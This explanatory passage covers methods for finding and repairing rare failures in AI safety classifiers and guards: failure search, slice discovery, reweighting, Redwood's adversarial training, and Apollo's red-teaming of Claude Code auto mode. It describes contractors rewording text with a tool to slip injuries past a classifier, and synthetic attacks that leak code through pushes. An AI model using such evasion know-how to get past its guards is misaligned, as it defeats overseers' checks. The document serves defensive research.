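Reviewers could instead learn a model's typical errors in advance. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) suggests two measures for deciding which errors to teach. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in a group of cases, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

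In the earlier calibration example, if the guard approved all 11,200 commands, it would make 260 errors, 80 of them among 200 pushes to an outside repository. The pushes would have a coverage of 80/260, or 31%, and an error ratio of 80/120, or 0.67. "Check where every push goes" would be a useful lesson because it is easy to remember and covers nearly a third of the errors.

An earlier study had found that teaching people about a language model's strengths and weaknesses did not improve their accuracy when they answered exam questions with its help. Stringham and colleagues thought this was the wrong test, because a person may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. They instead asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 people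 became better at predicting when the model would fail.

The study had no comparison group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The lessons also made some predictions worse. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. People seem to have applied the descriptions to questions where the descriptions didn't clearly fit. A programmer who learned that a guard is weak on pushes and strong on deletions might likewise stop checking an unusual deletion.

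Even if reviewers learn everything they are taught about a model's errors, the teaching covers only errors that follow a recognisable pattern, and better models may have fewer such patterns. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for topics where a model got at least one answer in three wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%.

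## Does searching for failures and training on them remove the rest?

Teaching reviewers about a model's errors leaves the errors in place, but a developer can search for failures and train the model on them, which researchers call adversarial training. In experiments so far, the failures this removed were mostly similar to the ones in the training data, so its effect depends heavily on which failures the search finds.

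### Searching where weaker versions failed

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested simulated cars that should not hit a wall and simulated humanoids that should not fall over. A typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a test of about 300,000 episodes, as many as it was trained on, would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

The researchers trained a second model to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so they used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. The tester draws many starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The median search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for the humanoids, and 5 instead of 1,000 for the cars. Including the time to train the predictor,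 a typical humanoid search took 76 minutes instead of 77 hours. The predictor can also help estimate the failure rate, with the correction from importance sampling.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. If a new ability brings a new kind of failure, the predictor has no examples of it to learn from. The search also covers only the starting conditions that the simulator generates, and it can find a failure only if the simulator detects it.

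A simpler search replays every situation in which the agent failed during training. It found no failures for the cars or for one of the five humanoids. Those agents had learned to handle the replayed situations but could still fail in others. A developer who retests a repaired guard only on its old mistakes could be misled in the same way.

### Finding weak groups automatically

Slice discovery software looks for groups of cases where a model does unusually badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group for which

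average loss in the group > average loss overall + *ε*,

where *ε* is a margin that the developer chooses. The cases should also have enough in common for a person to interpret the group. The software needs labelled cases from outside the training data, because large models fit their training data so closely that they make few errors on it.

*Domino* (2022) groups errors using a shared representation of images and text, so it can describe each group in words. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that such descriptions come from a separate model and may not match the real cause of the errors. Their method works on classifiers that first predict named features, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", then use them to make a diagnosis. It finds the features that most affect the wrong diagnoses, groups the errors by their scores on those features, and reports which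 features define each group.

Like the clustering of chest X-rays, these methods can only organise errors that have already occurred on labelled cases, so they can miss a rare failure. CB-SLICE also ranks the groups for review and multiplies each group's score by

1 − exp(−*N*/*τ*),

where *N* is roughly the number of errors in the group and *τ* is a setting. If *τ* is 50, a group of 100 errors keeps 86% of its score and a group of five keeps 10%. This keeps random noise off the top of the list, but it can push a rare and serious failure to the bottom.

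Researchers can't easily tell how many weak groups such a method has missed, because, as *HiBug2* (2025) points out, there is no ground truth for these groups. They can check whether the method finds a bias they already know about, but that is weaker evidence that it will find an unknown one.

### Redwood's attempt at a reliable filter

Redwood Research combined human attackers, software tools and repeated training. Its goal was a story system that, as far as the researchers could tell, never printed a sentence in which a character got hurt.

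Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 passages, each with three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth. About 10% of the proposed sentences were injurious. Contractors labelled the passages, and the researchers treated "unsure" labels as injurious to make the classifier cautious. They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and added the results to its training data.

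In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to be injurious. This added 1,492 training examples. In the second, which added 12,514 examples, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and contractors labelled the paraphrases that the classifier did not flag. In the third, which added 4,904, contractors used a tool to reword injurious passages. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and listed possible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most.

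People had to check the results because rewording a passage can remove the injury itself along with the signs of it. Ziegler told Filan in the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that another model couldn't do this checking, because if a model could reliably tell whether a passage was still injurious, Redwood should have used that model as the classifier.

The researchers measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a failure.

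| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. The final classifier also caught most of the passages that earlier versions had missed. Earlier versions usually missed the passages that the final classifier missed, so its remaining failures were mostly old ones that the training had not removed.

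The final classifier was not measurably better than the original on ordinary text. The researchers collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 were injurious, and each classifier missed two of the injurious ones. The test was too small to detect even a large improvement, because a classifier expected to miss two would miss none about 14% of the time by chance.

Both classifiers missed so few failures partly because the researchers set a very strict threshold. The final system rejected any sentence with an injury score above 0.18%, which excluded about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little damage to the stories because the language model could propose another sentence. In comparisons with unfiltered text, people preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. A task with only a few acceptable answers might not allow such a strict threshold.

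The miss rate on random passages also differs from the failure rate of the whole system, as Ziegler told Filan. The system keeps proposing sentences until the classifier accepts one, so a violent scene gives the classifier more chances to miss an injury. Suppose the classifier misses 0.08% of injuries and accepts 75% of harmless sentences. If 2.4% of the sentences proposed for a scene describe an injury, about one accepted sentence in 38,000 does. If 95% of the proposed sentences do, about one accepted sentence in 50 does.

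### Why the project fell short

Redwood later concluded that it had missed its goal by a wide margin. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures, and the researchers could still find blatant ones. One took about 40 minutes to find with the tool. In it, a character plainly died, but the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of an injury. Redwood also said that its first announcement of the results had been too positive.

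The researchers thought several of their own choices had weakened the adversarial training, so they did not conclude that the method can't work. Contractors used only a handful of strategies, and Redwood updated the classifier just once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. More frequent updates might have stopped each strategy from working and forced contractors to find new ones.

Most of the examples were also borderline. Redwood had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, which is easiest when the injury is only implied. The examples therefore included few blatant injuries disguised well enough to fool the classifier, so it is unsurprising that such failures remained.

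The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and did not learn the new examples well. With a threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages held out from training as harmless, although about two-thirds were injurious. It caught more of them in use only because the actual threshold was much stricter. The researchers also suspected that it had partly learned another shortcut, which was to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. That wouldn't necessarily help it recognise injuries in ordinary stories.

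Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of injury, which made the test depend on many ambiguous cases. He told Filan that he would rather test for a narrow set of clear failures and train the system to avoid a wider set, which would leave a margin of safety. He also wanted to study failures that require skill. A small model can let an injury through because it misunderstands the text, and a larger model might avoid that mistake without any adversarial training. Researchers would learn little from this about how to stop a capable system from deliberately causing harm.

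### Giving the weak group more weight

A developer who already has examples of a weak group can make them count for more in training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that makes up 5% of the examples contributes only 5% of the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead choose the model's parameters *θ* to minimise

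the maximum, over all groups *g*, of the average loss in group *g*.

Training then concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. In an example with invented numbers, a guard checks 10,000 commands, 500 of which push code to an outside repository.

| Training | Errors on 9,500 other commands | Errors on 500 pushes | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 (1%) | 200 (40%) | 2.95% |
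| Worst-group | 380 (4%) | 25 (5%) | 4.05% |

The error rate on pushes falls from 40% to 5%, but the overall error rate rises because the guard makes 285 more errors on other commands and only 175 fewer on pushes. The change is worthwhile if an error on a push does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an error on another command.

Worst-group training requires a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by training two models. They stop training the first one early, before it can memorise the data, and collect the set *E* of examples that it gets wrong. They then train a second model to minimise

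*λ* × (total loss on examples in *E*) + (total loss on all other examples).

Suppose that on its training data the first model makes the errors shown in the top row of the table, and *λ* is 10. The 200 misjudged pushes then count as 2,000 examples and the 95 other errors as 950. The pushes' share of the total weight rises from 5% to 18%, although nobody has told the software which commands are pushes.

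A more recent method, from Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, doesn't use the model's errors. It starts from a small set of trusted examples with group labels and measures how closely each training example resembles trusted examples from the weak groups with the same label. An example with a mismatch score *f* gets a weight proportional to

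exp(−*f*/*τ*),

so the closest matches count most. A smaller *τ* makes the differences in weight larger.

All three methods have greatly improved performance on the weakest group. In the hair-colour task below, the model must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the weakest group is blond men, who are rare in the training data. In the comment task, the model must recognise toxic comments, and comments are grouped by the identities they mention and whether they are toxic.

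| Task and method | Weakest group, ordinary training | Weakest group, new method | Average, ordinary training | Average, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, worst-group | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Hair colour, two-pass | 47.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| Hair colour, trusted examples | 47.7% | 90.4% | 94.9% | 91.2% |
| Comments, two-pass | 57.4% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Comments, trusted examples | 58.6% | 71.0% | 92.1% | 89.9% |

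The methods lowered average accuracy by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. When classifying comments as toxic or non-toxic, they still got about 30% of the weakest group wrong, and the best of the 12 methods that Jo and colleagues compared got 27% of that group wrong. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well on this task as worst-group training.

Worst-group training can also bring no improvement over ordinary training. A large network can memorise every training example, including those in the weakest group, so even that group's training loss falls close to zero. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to this point on the hair-colour task, ordinary and worst-group training both scored 41.1% on the weakest group. The 88.3% in the table came from stopping training before the network had memorised the data.

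### Unknown groups and wrong labels

In the two-pass method, the developer still has to choose settings such as *λ* and how long to train the first model, and choosing them well seems to require knowing the weak group. Liu and colleagues chose them by checking accuracy on the weakest group in a smaller set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, accuracy on the weakest group fell from 81.1% to 40.6% on the hair colour task and from 86.7% to 62.5% on a task that involved telling waterbirds from landbirds. The labelled set can be small, since 119 images were enough for the bird task, but someone has to know which groups to label.

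Another approach minimises the average loss on the examples the model does worst on, such as the worst 10%, whatever group they belong to. In principle, this covers any weak group that is large enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy on the weakest group of comments only from 57.4% to 60.5%. The worst examples kept changing during training, and many came from other groups.

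Wrong labels cause a further problem, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong. Suppose 190 of the 9,500 other commands in the example have wrong labels. The first model's predictions will differ from most of those labels. With *λ* at 10, these commands will count as about 1,900 examples, almost as many as the misjudged pushes, so the second model's training would give heavy weight to false labels.

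*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that in 11 experiments with noisy labels, an average of 75% of the examples with the highest loss were mislabelled. Some of the data sets had far more wrong labels than a careful developer would accept, so the share would usually be lower in safety data. Deleting all high-loss examples is not safe, because a rare dangerous case with a correct label can also have a high loss.

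Even when the groups are known, wrong labels can make worst-group training much less effective. On the bird task, Jo and colleagues found that it scored 90.6% on the weakest group with the original labels, but 52.2% after they flipped 30% of the training labels at random. Their own method fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%. It gives little weight to a landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird", because the picture doesn't look much like the trusted pictures of waterbirds on land.

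Wrong labels can do more damage when they are concentrated in the weak groups, as they might be if people also mislabel dangerous cases that look ordinary. A method that corrects each label by comparing it with similar examples scored 88.1% when 10% of the labels in the weak groups were wrong, but 7.5% when 60% were, because most of the similar examples were then mislabelled too. With 60% wrong, Jo and colleagues' method still scored 78.3%.

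Good labels on a small set of examples can therefore matter more than moderately good labels on everything. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a small, carefully labelled set, and its method lost little accuracy on the weakest group when up to 40% of the other labels were wrong. But such a set helps only with the groups it contains. Jo and colleagues describe groups missing from it as an open problem, and reweighting cannot increase the influence of a kind of case that is absent from the training data.

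### The hardening of auto mode

In 2026, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to find and fix weaknesses in Claude Code's auto mode. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks, along with recommendations, and withheld another. After Anthropic changed auto mode's classifier, Apollo tested it on the withheld attacks.

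On this held-out set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures are roughly consistent. If the old classifier missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss half of those (6%) plus 2% of the other 88% (1.8%), or about 7.8%.

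The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had received. The improvement probably carried over because the main change was to give the classifier information it had lacked, including whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, which the programmer in the first example failed to check. The classifier can now recognise a leak even if the command looks nothing like an earlier attack.

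However, the same company produced both sets of attacks, so the test is weaker evidence about attackers who use different methods. Anthropic also didn't report whether the new classifier blocks more harmless commands. A stricter classifier would catch more attacks even if it were no better at distinguishing them from ordinary work. The 2% of catches it lost, though, suggests Anthropic did more than tighten the threshold.

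Those lost catches also limit what repeated repairs could achieve. Suppose every round caught half of the remaining misses and lost 2% of the existing catches. A miss rate of *m* would become

0.5*m* + 0.02(1 − *m*).

If every round worked as well as the first, the failure rate would fall from 12% to 7.8%, then 5.7%, then 4.7%, but never below about 3.8%. At that level, the system would stop catching as many attacks in each round as it started catching. Later rounds might do better or worse than the first. A developer can reduce the number of attacks that the system stops catching by keeping earlier attacks in the test set and rejecting changes that miss too many of them.

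### When a repair reaches new cases

Training on known failures can also fix undiscovered ones that have the same cause. In one experiment with the two-pass method, Liu and colleagues replaced every bird picture that the first model had got wrong with a random picture from the same group. Accuracy on the weakest group fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the second model's performance depended on having enough pictures of the same kind rather than the particular ones that had caused errors.

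Repairing one group of failures can also reduce failures in related groups. *HiBug2* describes an experiment that used 20 matching images to repair one error slice, defined by an object's colour and pose. The model also improved on slices that shared only the colour or only the pose, so several apparent weaknesses probably had a common cause. Similarly, repairing the refusal shortcut in guard models for refusals at the start of a response also helped with refusals in the middle and at the end.

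In Redwood's project, training made new attacks of a familiar type harder to find but had no measurable effect on the classifier's rare mistakes on ordinary text. The two kinds of failure may have had different causes. Contractors searched for wordings that hid an injury, while the mistakes on ordinary text may have come from many unrelated flaws in what the classifier had learned, in which case fixing one would do little to fix the others.

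A developer can test whether a repair works on other kinds of failure by leaving one kind out of the training. For example, the developer could train a guard on leaks through code pushes and then test it on leaks through file uploads, which it had also missed before. If it now catches more of the uploads without blocking more harmless ones, it has probably learned something about leaks in general. If it catches only the pushes, the developer should expect other kinds of leak to get through as often as before.
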